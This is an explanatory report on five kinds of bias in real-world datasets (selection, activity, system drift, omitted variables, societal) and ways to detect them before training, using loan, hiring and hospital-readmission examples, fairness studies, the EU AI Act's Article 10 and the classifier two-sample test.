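# Five common kinds of bias in real-world datasets and how to identify each

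## What bias in a dataset means, and five places it comes from

Data bias is a systematic difference between what a dataset records and what people take it to represent. It matters most in machine learning, where a program called a model finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such models to judge loan applications, and search engines use them to rank results. The teams that build them often use existing data, such as clicks, repayments, diagnoses and star ratings, much of which was recorded as a by-product of other work. Nobody designed those records to be a fair sample, so a model trained on them learns their distortions as well as real patterns.

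A loan model is a convenient place to meet the basic terms. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, use one as their running example. The *target population* is the people, events or cases on which the lender will use the model, so in this case future applicants. A *feature* is a recorded property of a case that the model takes as input, such as income or number of credit cards. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here whether the person paid back an earlier loan. (Suresh and Guttag's own usage is slightly different. They call the people a finished model meets the "use population" and keep "target population" for the group that the data collectors had in mind. The two can come apart: data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly.)

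A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody measured. A lender can observe a credit score but not creditworthiness, so the score is a proxy. Data of this kind contain many proxies. A hospital file records whether a patient was diagnosed with a condition, which is different from whether the patient has it, and the difference is largest for patients whom doctors tend to misdiagnose. Police files record arrests, which depend on where the police were looking as well as on where the crimes were.

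### Why a bigger file does not help

Bias in a dataset is error that pushes in one direction. Random errors, such as a clerk typing some incomes too high and others too low, roughly cancel over thousands of entries, but bias doesn't. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, therefore define bias as systematic error and point out that a larger sample does not reduce it.

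Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose 60% of all applicants would repay a loan, but the bank's file covers only the people it approved, and 70% of those repaid. An analyst estimates the repayment rate for all applicants from *n* of these records. The expected squared error is

(0.70 − 0.60)² + (0.70 × 0.30)/*n*

where the left-hand term is the bias, squared, and the right-hand term is the random error. Only the right-hand term has an *n* in it. With 25 records the analyst's estimate is good to within about 18 percentage points either way, so a typical result would be "somewhere between 52% and 88%", which is vague but does include the truth. With 2,500 records it would be "between 68% and 72%". The analyst now has a hundred times the data and a confident wrong answer.

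"Bias" has other meanings, which cause some confusion. Hoiem separates several of them in *Data Bias and Fair ML*, a lecture for a University of Illinois course. In machine-learning theory, the word can mean that a model is too simple for the pattern it has to fit, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. In psychology, it means faulty thinking. Hoiem defines data bias as training data that are more limited than the data the model is used on, or different from them.

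That last definition is a comparison, like every other definition of data bias. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias is not an objective property of a system and only has meaning relative to a chosen reference. The bank's file is a good record of approved loans, but it becomes biased when someone treats it as a record of all applicants.

Adding data of a different kind sometimes helps, depending on where the bias came from. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues with what looks like the same problem. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves because the original data had too few of these examples. The other builds a model to pick lab technicians from their résumés, using ratings that people had given to earlier candidates, and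 finds that it rarely picks women. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes because the problem was skewed ratings rather than too few examples, and the new ratings have the same skew.

Suresh and Guttag also express this in notation. Let *X* and *Y* be the features and outcomes we would ideally know for the whole population. A sampling step *s* selects some of the cases, and two measuring steps, *r* and *t*, turn the ideal features and outcomes into the proxies recorded in the dataset. Collecting data on more women changes *s*, which is where the fault in the heart-attack model was. No change to *s* could fix the hiring model, because its fault was in *t*, the step that turned "a good technician" into "a high rating".

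### The path of one record

Following a single record through a working system makes it easier to see where bias enters. For example, a job-search site's owners might want a model that predicts which listings suit which users.

A job site's data leave out everyone who looks for work only through friends or a card in a shop window. If those people want different jobs from the site's users, the data have *selection bias*. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes selection bias as an association between what is being studied and whatever makes some data more likely to be present than others. People who live far from a service, or can't afford it, may never appear in the data it collects.

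The site then shows the person perhaps ten of its thousands of listings. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that people can only click on what they see. A listing that nobody saw has no clicks, so in the log it can look just like a listing that everybody saw and disliked. This is selection bias again, applied to listings instead of people. What the site shows may also depend on who is looking. Mehrabi and colleagues describe an advertisement for science and engineering jobs that was intended to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it, because younger women are a more expensive audience to advertise to. A log from such a campaign would show women clicking less on engineering jobs, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a preference. This is *societal bias*, in which unequal treatment affects what gets recorded.

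If one user clicks on two job listings in a month and another clicks on two hundred, and each click makes a row in the file, the second user counts a hundred times as much as the first. This is *activity bias*, a term that has another meaning in research on online advertising. Bias can also come from an *omitted variable*, something that affects what users do but isn't recorded. For example, people who own a car are more likely to apply for a job twenty miles away, but the site never asks about cars. It does record age and postcode, which are related to car ownership, so the model's estimates for age and postcode will include some of the effect of owning a car.

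*System drift* occurs when engineers change the software that produces or records the data. For example, a log might count a click as soon as a page opens, then, after a redesign in April, only once the user has stayed for five seconds. Recorded clicks would drop even though users were behaving as before. A new ranking formula causes drift before any click is logged, because it changes what users have the chance to click on.

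Finally, an analyst turns the log into a label. They might treat pressing "apply" as a sign that the job was suitable, or they might use the employer's rating of the candidate. Both are proxies. The rating carries any prejudice the employer had, so societal bias enters a second time, by the same route as in the lab-technician example.

The owners will then train the next version of the model on this record. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of a search engine. Users mostly interact with the top few results, and the engine's operators use those interactions to decide what to rank highly, so the top results grow more popular because they were at the top. This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's output determines the data it is next trained on. It can enlarge a small distortion from any of the steps above.

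### Five kinds and a question for each

| Kind of bias | What it is | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A case's chance of getting into the dataset is related to the thing under study. | Which cases had little or no chance of being recorded? |
| Activity | Records follow how active people are, so very active people or days dominate. | How many people produced half the records? |
| System drift | The system that produces or records the data changes over time. | What changed in the recording system during the period? |
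| Omitted variables | Something affects the outcome, is related to the recorded features and is missing from the data. | What affected the outcome but is not in the file? |
| Societal | Records carry prejudice or unequal treatment from society into the data. | Would the record be the same if the person belonged to another group? |

Some of these questions are much harder to answer than others. Anyone with a file that identifies its users can answer the activity question in a few minutes by sorting users by number of records and counting how many of the top users it takes to reach half the total. Answering the drift question requires a history of the software or an engineer who remembers how it changed. The selection and omitted-variable questions are about things missing from the file, so answering them requires at least some outside information. The societal question is about the same person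 belonging to a different group, which never happened and so can't be looked up.

The five kinds also overlap. A new ranking formula is system drift, but it also changes the selection because it changes which listings have a chance of being clicked. One could describe activity bias as a sort of selection in which more active people get extra chances to enter the dataset. The grouping is practical because each kind requires a different check.

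### How other lists divide the same ground

This report's list of five is not standard. *What Does Information Science Offer for Data Science Research?* (2025), a review of writing on data ethics, also lists five types, which are sampling, availability, methodological, contextual and interpretation bias. Only sampling bias clearly matches a type in this report, and according to the review, some authors call it selection bias. *Foundations and Scoping of Data Science* (2023) lists collection, selection, stability and aggregation bias. It puts societal bias under collection, because people's answers reflect the society they live in, and uses "historical bias" as another name for drift. In Suresh and Guttag's framework, "historical bias" means that the world itself leads the model to harmful results, even when the sampling and measurement are perfect. Whether a faithful record of an unequal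 world counts as biased is disputed. Anyone comparing lists has to read the definitions, because the same name can mean different things.

Suresh and Guttag sort bias into seven categories by the stage of a project. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people are making the data. Aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias arise while people build, test and use the model. Selection bias corresponds to their representation bias, and societal bias to historical bias plus some of measurement bias. Activity bias, drift and omitted variables have no category of their own, although they give thirty-year-old data about Boston as an example of representation bias. Their framework is better than the five kinds in this report for planning a whole project, but less direct for someone who has just been handed a year of click logs, because four of its seven categories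 concern what happens after the data exist.

Mehrabi and colleagues list 19 types of bias and four subtypes, arranged around a loop from data to algorithm to user and back to data. They define omitted variable bias more loosely, as leaving important variables out of the *model*. That would include a column that was in the file but that the modeller dropped, which is much easier to fix. Their closest category to system drift is "temporal bias", which concerns changes in people. For instance, Twitter users might start a discussion under a hashtag and then continue it without the hashtag. A researcher who counted the hashtag would see what looked like a collapse in interest. This isn't system drift, because the recording software didn't change, though the two would look much the same on a chart.

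The more recent taxonomy by Maghool and Ceravolo is longer still, with 30 types in four groups: social, data representation, measurement and decision, and usage. It also covers systems that generate text and images, where the wording of a request can skew the output. The borders between groups are arbitrary. For example, the taxonomy puts survivorship bias, as when someone studies successful start-ups and forgets the ones that folded, under social bias, though most people would probably call it selection bias. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is closest to the five kinds in this report. It treats historical, measurement, representation and omitted variable bias as the basic building blocks.

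Measurement bias appears in several of these lists and is the most obvious thing missing from the five. Imagine a clinic whose scale reads two kilograms heavy all year. Every patient is in the file once, nothing changed, no relevant variable is absent, and the scale treats everyone alike. All five questions get a reassuring answer and every weight is wrong. (If somebody repairs the scale in June, the clinic has system drift, and the problem becomes much easier to spot.)

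The five sources also exclude bias that modelling adds. Mehrabi and colleagues reserve the term "algorithmic bias" for bias that is absent from the input data and comes purely from the algorithm. Suresh and Guttag cite work by Hooker and colleagues on model compression. Making a model smaller can widen the gap in performance between common and rare kinds of case, because a model with limited capacity retains the most frequent features. A single model for everybody can also fail even when every group is equally represented in the data. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so one formula may suit some patients badly.

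Bias can also come from how people use the resulting model. NIST, the US standards institute, argues that efforts to deal with AI bias concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook human and institutional causes. Suresh and Guttag give an example from the criminal courts. Officials have taken tools built to predict whether a defendant will reoffend and used them to help decide how long a sentence should be, which inspecting the training data would not have revealed.

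## Why the data are checked before a model is trained

Developers usually test a model by setting aside part of the dataset, often a quarter, training the model on the rest, and counting how often its predictions match the labels in the part they set aside. This test catches a model that has memorised its examples instead of learning a pattern. It does not catch bias in the dataset, because the held-out cases come from the same dataset and share any errors in how it was recorded.

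### A perfect score and a hundred missed people

Suppose an employer has records on two groups of 1,000 applicants, A and B, and 400 people in each group are qualified for the job. The labels come from past assessments by managers, who recognised all 400 qualified people in group A but marked 100 of the 400 in group B as unqualified. A developer trains a model on part of these records, and the model learns to reproduce the managers' labels perfectly.

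| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly qualified | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified according to the labels | 400 | 300 |
| Model's score on the held-out test | 100% | 100% |
| Qualified people the model misses | 0 | 100 |

The model is wrong about 100 people out of 2,000, so its true accuracy is 95%, but nobody could calculate that from the file. Splitting the score by group doesn't help, because the score is 100% in both groups, and neither does using a bigger test set from the same file.

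The problem is worse if the developer is choosing between two models, because the less accurate one can score higher. A model that identified all 800 qualified people would disagree with the labels on 100 of the 2,000 cases. It would score about 95% on the held-out test, lower than the model that misses those people.

Some of the problem is visible before training. The managers labeled 40% of group A and 30% of group B as qualified. The developer can't tell from these figures whether the gap is real, but they do suggest where to look. Independent assessors could then re-examine 100 people from each group whom the managers had marked as unqualified. They would find none who were qualified in the group A sample and about 14 in the group B sample, since the managers were wrong about 100 of the 700 people they rejected in group B.

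How the developer picks the held-out cases makes some difference. A random quarter of the file has the same faults as the rest, so the clinic's faulty scale would distort the weights in the test cases too. Holding out the most recent months, or one whole hospital, makes a tougher test, and a bad score can expose differences between periods or places. But it would not expose the problem in the employer's data if the managers had judged people the same way throughout.

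### Data cascades

Problems in data can compound and do damage later in a project. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) calls such problems *data cascades*. The study is based on interviews with 53 people who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, credit and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West African countries. The researchers found at least one data cascade in 92% of the interviewees' accounts, and two or more in 45.3%.

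The most common cause, in 54.7% of accounts, was physical conditions that the training data didn't reflect. Models trained on clean data failed when, for example, the weather moved a camera or specks of dust appeared on an image used to detect eye disease. In 43.4%, developers had made decisions about data from a field they didn't know well. Conflicting incentives came up in 32.1%, often because nurses, farmers or patrollers had to collect data on top of their ordinary jobs. Poor documentation came up in 20.8%.

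One of the wildlife cases shows the held-out problem in practice. A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers told them that the predicted places were wrong. After further discussion, the team learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Testing the model on held-out records could not have revealed this, because the attacks were missing from those records too. The patrollers could have explained the problem before the team built the model.

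One practical reason to check data early is that the people who know how the data were collected are still available, as are their notes. An aquaculture team collecting data in a Nordic ocean recorded even the time of a lunch break, and later used that note to diagnose a fault and save a large part of the dataset. Another reason is that the team can still correct the collection. A wildlife researcher in the US received location data that were useless for the model because people in the field had often left a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes. Anyone who had looked at the timestamps in the first week could have fixed this by changing the settings. Some data cascades, in which early data problems cause further problems downstream, took two or three years to come to light.

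By that time the model may also be influencing its own training data. *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing* (Shome, Cruz and van Deursen, 2024) describes it as standard practice to combine the data a deployed model receives with the model's predictions and train the next version on the result. Each round makes it harder to work out what the records would have looked like without the model.

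The 92% reflects what participants remembered and chose to mention, and Sambasivan and colleagues recruited them partly through professional networks and personal contacts. It is therefore not an estimate of how often AI projects go wrong. They also judged that most cascades were avoidable, which is plausible for the GPS app, but nobody reran the projects with better checks to find out. Later studies have measured bias more directly, first in a dataset and then in the models that developers train on it.

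### Does bias in the data predict bias in the model?

Shome and colleagues used two measures, both of which compare how often two groups get the favourable outcome. With *Y* = 1 for a favourable label, they are

difference = P(*Y* = 1 | group B) − P(*Y* = 1 | group A)

ratio = P(*Y* = 1 | group B) / P(*Y* = 1 | group A)

For the employer's file, the difference is 30% − 40%, or minus ten percentage points, and the ratio is 0.75. A developer can calculate both from the labels before training. Replacing *Y* with the model's predictions gives the same measures for the model.

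The researchers used five public datasets, ranging from 1,000 to 45,222 records. Some include more than one sensitive attribute, such as race and sex, and treating each attribute separately gave eight cases. They trained four types of model on each case 50 times, reshuffling the records each time, for a total of 1,600 rounds. Then they checked whether the data measure and the model measure rose and fell together.

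With smaller training samples, which differed more from one round to the next, the data and model measures were mostly correlated. The correlation weakened as the samples grew. When the number of features varied instead, there was mostly no correlation, because the data measures use only labels and group membership. Adding a feature can therefore change the model without changing those measures.

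Shome and colleagues suggest that the correlation weakens in larger samples because a model with enough data can get around some of the bias. Another explanation fits at least as well. Large samples from the same file overlap so much that the data measure hardly changes between rounds, so it can't track changes in anything else. The researchers mention this lack of variation when they discuss the weak correlations.

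In the hiring example, the two measures agree exactly, with a ten-point gap in both the labels and the predictions, but even this agreement doesn't show whether the gap is real. The study supports only the claim that models tend to reproduce the gaps in their labels and that a simple count can reveal this risk before an expensive training run.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Heritage*, got around part of this problem by putting the bias in themselves. They worked with AffectNet, a large collection of facial photographs from the internet with a label for the emotion in each. It is a good example of a dataset that passes an obvious check and fails a slightly better one. Its training images show 142,931 women and 139,922 men, which is nearly even. But women make up 60% of the happy faces and only 28% of the angry ones. (These figures depend on another model's guesses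 at gender, because the photographs came without that information.)

The researchers made smaller datasets from balanced subsets of AffectNet, with known amounts of skew by gender or race. Some had too many or too few images of one group across all emotions. Others were skewed only among happy faces, or in opposite directions among angry and sad faces. Including repeats, this gave 198 pairs of dataset and trained model.

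Skew within particular emotions carried over into the models far more than skew in the overall numbers. Cramér's V, a standard measure of how closely group and label are associated, had rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.70 with all seven measures of model bias. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put the datasets in exactly the same order. For overall balance, the correlations were between -0.15 and 0.15. Overall balance did matter when the researchers varied nothing else, and its correlation with one measure of model bias then reached 0.83. Still, when time is limited, it is more useful to count the groups within each label of a dataset like this before checking the totals.

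The data measures were also wrong in one comparison. They indicated more bias in the datasets with skewed happy faces than in those with skewed angry and sad faces, but the models trained on the angry-and-sad datasets were more biased in most cases.

Error rates also rose by up to 5% for models trained on the most gender-skewed datasets. The researchers could see this because they tested every model on AffectNet's own test images, which were much less skewed than the training sets. If they had instead held out part of each skewed dataset for testing, the test images would have had the same skew, which could have hidden much of the increase in errors.

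Baumann also added biases to synthetic data and found that unfairness in the model did not grow in proportion to the historical bias in the dataset. Leaving out a feature made the model less accurate but generally created no gap between groups by itself, though it could when combined with another bias. The size of a problem in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect the model.

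Bias in a dataset can affect how fair a model's outcomes are even when the model's decision process treats groups alike. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports a statistically significant effect in experiments with such models.

Unbiased training data don't guarantee a fair model, although Shome and colleagues assume that they do. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), another study of facial expressions, points out that a model's design or training can introduce bias even when the dataset scores well. A dataset that scores badly can also yield a fair model if developers correct for the bias during training.

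In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes that all learned from the same text. The version with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, made more assumptions about people's gender than the version with 160 million, even when a sentence left the gender open. Bias could also appear suddenly partway through training. Stopping the larger model's training early could improve fairness by 92.5% while reducing accuracy on a language test by 1.7%. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the text alone, because it was the same each time.

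*Position* (2026) calls for more research on how models change during training. It states that no theory yet predicts a model's behaviour from the characteristics of its data, so developers who adjust a dataset to make a model fairer are working by trial and error.

Checking the data first therefore lets developers find faults in the records while someone can still repair them, but it doesn't predict how a given model will behave. A model may make more errors for one group than another, and developers can't measure this until the model exists. They have to compare error rates after training, and again once the model is in use on new cases. They need labels they can trust for those comparisons, or they will repeat the employer's mistake.

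### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require such checks for "high-risk" AI. This category includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, applies to training data, testing data and the validation data that developers use to tune a model. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must do so "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. They must also take measures against the biases they find. Their data practices must cover where the data came from, what they assume the data measure and represent,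 and which gaps prevent compliance.

The data must suit the system's purpose and be "sufficiently representative". They must also be free of errors and gaps "to the best extent possible". In its summary on the same page, the Commission calls for error-free data without that qualification, but the summary is not legally binding. The article also requires providers to consider where and in what setting people will use the system, so data from one country may not suit a system used in another.

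Article 10 gives no number for "sufficiently representative" and no method for the examination. Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal with bias more directly. ISO/IEC TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems and AI-aided decision making, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers the treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression tasks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the law to delay Article 10, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date for hiring, credit and other listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

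The same amendment moved the rule on sensitive data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. A provider can't compare labels across ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, and data-protection law restricts the use of that information. Article 4a allows providers to use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must keep it secure, pass it to nobody else, and delete it once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. The European Union also extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to those that develop or use other AI, without requiring them to check for anything. Article 4a already applies, so providers can start their checks before the duty to check takes effect.

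## Reconstructing how the data were made and exploring them

Before opening the file to look for bias, the developer writes down the target population, what one row stands for, who or what created the rows, when, under which rules, and who assigned the label. Most of the answers have to come from documents and people who know the system.

A public dataset on diabetes shows how much the answers matter. Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, built it from American hospital records to study whether testing patients' HbA1c went with fewer return visits. Other people now use the data to train models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. For a model like that, the answers would be:

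| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Target population | Future hospital patients with diabetes, some of whom may need extra care after they leave |
| One row | One hospital stay, not one patient |
| Creator | Staff at 130 US hospitals that used record software from the company Cerner and volunteered to share their data |
| Period | 1999 to 2008 |
| Rules for inclusion | A stay of 1 to 14 days with a diabetes diagnosis on record, lab tests and medication |
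| Label | Readmission within 30 days, which the researchers worked out from later stays in the same database |

The most worrying problem is that a patient who went back to a different hospital could count as "not readmitted", because the database left out care from providers outside each hospital's own network. Patients who died during the stay also count as "not readmitted". Strack and colleagues removed deaths and discharges to hospices before their analysis, but the public file of 101,766 stays still includes them. A model trained on that file could learn that dying patients are unlikely to come back, which is true but doesn't help decide who needs care.

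No plot would reveal either problem, because a plot only shows the values in the file. A plot can show that patients' weight is missing from 97% of the stays, but not why. The likely reason is that hospitals didn't have to store weight in a structured form before a 2009 law. Someone who saw only the blanks might guess that doctors had weighed just the patients they were worried about.

### Datasheets

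A datasheet is a document in which a dataset's creators answer questions like these for later users. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions cover why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. There are more than fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022).

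Several of the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" bear directly on bias. If the dataset is a sample, what is it a sample of, and how did the creators check that it was representative? Why is information missing? Did the creators keep the raw data? Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they want creators to read them before collecting any data. They oppose automating the answers because the main purpose of the exercise is to make the creators think.

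They tried the questions on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs released in 2007 for research on face recognition. The photographs came from online news stories, so the set represents people who get into the news. Of the people in it, 77.5% are male, 83.5% are White and fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under. Those figures come from a different research team, who published them seven years after the release. Whether the people in the photographs knew about the collection is "Unknown". Even this model datasheet contains a slip, giving 5,749 people in one place and 5,649 in another. (The breakdown into 1,680 people with several photographs and 4,069 with one adds up to the larger number.)

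A datasheet is a statement by its writers, and Gebru and colleagues say that it does not prove what a dataset contains. It also takes time to write and can expose a company to legal risk. But without one, users usually have to guess how the data were made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset that lacks a datasheet, and that the datasheet record how people filled in missing values so that the next user doesn't have to work it out from the data.

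The diabetes data have a short version on the website of the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets. One answer there is that a standard split into training and test data could be used. Seeing the problem with this requires knowing that each row is a hospital stay. A random split can put one patient's first stay in the training data and the second in the test data, which would make the test easier than predicting for new patients.

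### Six steps through the file

Exploratory data analysis means examining a dataset with counts, summaries and plots before fitting a model to it. For a table of records about people, a sensible order is:

| Step | What might turn up | Bias it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count rows and distinct people | A few people with a great many rows | Activity |
| 2. Tabulate missing and impossible values by group, source and date | Gaps concentrated in one group, hospital or month | Selection, system drift, societal |
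| 3. Compare group shares with an external benchmark, a trusted figure from outside the dataset | A group that is rarer in the file than in the target population | Selection |
| 4. Compare label rates by group | One group gets the favourable label less often | Societal, selection, omitted variables |
| 5. Plot everything against time | A sudden jump, or one extremely busy day | System drift, activity |
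| 6. Read individual records | Duplicates, odd codes, outcomes that nothing in the row explains | Omitted variables, and sometimes any of the others |

Each step can only suggest a bias, since different causes can produce the same pattern in the data. The tutorial *Detection and mitigating bias in EHR data* applies several of these steps to the diabetes file using ehrapy, a software package for analysing electronic health records.

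Strack and colleagues kept only each patient's first stay and dropped the deaths and hospice discharges, which left 69,984 of the 101,766 rows. About 9% of the remaining stays led to a readmission within 30 days, compared with 11.1% in the half of the full file that the ehrapy tutorial uses for training. The rate is lower because patients who keep returning supply more rows, and a larger share of those rows end in a readmission. Dropping the deaths can't explain the difference, because removing people who could not have been readmitted raises the rate.

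Most columns in the diabetes file have few missing values, but HbA1c is mostly blank. Doctors tested it in only 18.4% of the stays that Strack and colleagues analysed, and the tutorial's plot shows more testing after emergency admissions than after referrals. The recorded results therefore come from patients whose doctors chose to order the test. Untested patients were also more likely to be readmitted soon (9.4%, against 8.7% of all tested patients). Perhaps doctors who order the test pay more attention to diabetes in general, though the data can't establish the cause. Deleting every row with a blank would leave patients who differ from the full group.

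The ehrapy tutorial shows why the pattern of gaps matters more than their number. Randomly deleting 30% of the entries for number of medications barely changed the average. Deleting entries more often for longer stays lowered it from 16.02 to 14.66, because patients who stayed longer took more medications. Software that estimated the missing entries from length of stay brought the average back to 16.04. This worked because length of stay was in the file. If staff had lost the medication sheets of confused patients, and nobody had recorded confusion, the file would not have contained the information needed to correct the average.

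Some missing values are recorded as if they were real ones. Wood (2022), in *Responsible Data Science*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, gives the examples of 99999 as a postcode and Alabama as a state. Alabama comes first in an alphabetical menu, so people may have selected it by default. Google's *Fairness*, a module of an online course, uses an invented file about rescue dogs that includes a labrador with an implausible age of 35. In another exercise, 1,500 of 5,000 dogs have no entry for temperament. If the gaps affect all dogs from big cities, a model could end up less accurate for small dogs, because city dogs may be smaller than country dogs. This could happen even though the gaps affect every breed from those cities equally.

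### Group shares and label rates

Two simple measurements cover the third and fourth steps. The first is group imbalance. If a file has *n*A rows from group A and *n*B rows from group B, then

group imbalance = (*n*A − *n*B) / (*n*A + *n*B)

The imbalance is 0 when the groups are the same size and 1 when everyone belongs to group A. A loan file with 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B has an imbalance of (800 − 200)/1,000, or 0.6. If 60% of real applicants belong to group A and 40% to group B, the target population's imbalance is only 0.2, so group B is underrepresented in the file.

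In the diabetes file, women slightly outnumber men, with an imbalance of 0.08. The imbalance between the groups labeled Caucasian (74.8% of stays) and African American (18.9%) is 0.60. This number means little without a benchmark. The ehrapy tutorial points out that a perfectly balanced sample can still be biased, because if a disease is more common in one group, a representative sample of patients will be uneven. The right benchmark here would be all hospital patients who have diabetes, rather than the US population.

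A benchmark should also come from a different recording process. Wood compares drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. The survey is useful because people can report drug use whether or not the police stopped them.

Developers need to repeat the comparison after each filter. The tutorial restricts the diabetes file to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with severe illnesses. The remaining patients are mostly old, as expected. Less obviously, the racial imbalance also gets worse.

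The second measurement is the difference in label rates, also used in the hiring example, which is group B's rate minus group A's. Suppose 480 of the 800 loan applicants in group A repaid, and 90 of the 200 in group B. The rates are 60% and 45%, so the difference is minus 15 percentage points.

Chance alone could account for some of that. A 95% margin of error for the difference is about

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/800 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.08

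or 8 points either way, so there probably is a gap. But if group B had only 20 people and 9 of them repaid, the difference would still be minus 15 points, while the margin would be 22. The developer couldn't rule out that there was no gap at all.

Small groups are a problem in the diabetes file, which has only 641 stays by Asian patients. The ehrapy tutorial merges the Asian, Hispanic and "Other" patients before comparing groups, which makes the figures more stable but could hide opposite problems in different groups. It keeps patients of unknown race separate, which proved useful because its model later missed 61% of early readmissions in that group, against 46% among Caucasian patients. The unknown-race group is small, though, so the 61% figure is imprecise.

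### Time and individual records

For the fifth step, a developer would plot the number of rows per week, the share of blanks, the group shares, the label rate and the average of each numerical feature. This can't be done with the tutorial's version of the diabetes file, which covers ten years of care but has no date column. Strack and colleagues mention that the recommended treatment of diabetes in hospital changed over this period, but a user of the file can't tell which stays came before the change.

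Reading individual records is slow and easy to skip, but it catches details that become misleading when summarized. In one of the tutorial's invented examples, two healthcare providers see patients with type 2 diabetes. One enters the disease under the general code E11 and the other uses E11.9, for type 2 diabetes without complications. A chart of codes by provider makes it look as if they treat different illnesses. Anyone who read a dozen records from each, with a list of the codes to hand, would probably see that both treat the same disease.

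It's best to read records with someone who does the work they describe. A developer could show a nurse the records of 20 hospital stays with the outcome hidden and ask what else she would want to know before guessing which patients were readmitted. If she keeps asking whether the patient lives alone, living alone may be an omitted variable.

### Training a model to tell two samples apart

Comparing samples one column at a time can miss differences that involve several columns together. The classifier test compares all the columns at once. The developer combines two samples, adds a column for which sample each row came from, and trains a model to predict that column from the others. Then they measure the model's accuracy on held-out rows. If the samples are the same size and come from the same population, the model can do no better than guessing, which is 50% accurate. Accuracy clearly above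 that shows that the samples differ.

The two samples might be the training file and a few thousand recent cases from the target population, or the records from before and after a software change. Developers should first remove anything that directly reveals which sample a record came from, such as a date or a hospital's ID number. If the model can still tell the samples apart, the features it relied on suggest where to look for bias.

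In the best-known version of the test, described in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a model to identify which of 12 object-recognition datasets an image came from. The model was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Because some datasets had more city scenes and others more countryside, Torralba and Efros repeated the test with images from five datasets, cropped to show only cars. The model scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset was heavily weighted toward side views, and another had a lot of racing cars.

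These differences made models perform worse on other datasets. Torralba and Efros trained models to recognise images containing cars and measured average precision, a score out of 100. The models averaged 53.4 on new images from the dataset each had trained on, and 27.5 on images from other datasets.

The problem persists in larger collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a model to identify which of three huge collections an internet image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three samples from a single collection. A model could memorise which training image belonged to which sample, but it scored only about 33% on new images, as expected when the samples don't differ systematically.

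It is less clear which features the model used. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that much of the success comes from image resolution. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and shrinking them all to one size leaves faint traces. The researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures at a size common in one collection, and their three models assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection. When they grouped real images by content, without giving the software the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 46.95% of the time.

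Saleknia and Sabokrou describe that as near chance, which seems too strong when chance is 33.3%. Their method also looks for the most natural groups in the images, which may not match the collections even when the collections differ in content. Still, the textures show that a high score can come from something unrelated to the content of the pictures.

The test also works on text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) applied it to three collections used to train language models. All three came from the same archive of web pages and had gone through similar cleaning, yet a model identified the source of a passage 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. On two of the collections, the model scored about 87%, while two researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, bullet points and other formatting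 cut the model's score to 72.4%, so formatting explained only part of the difference.

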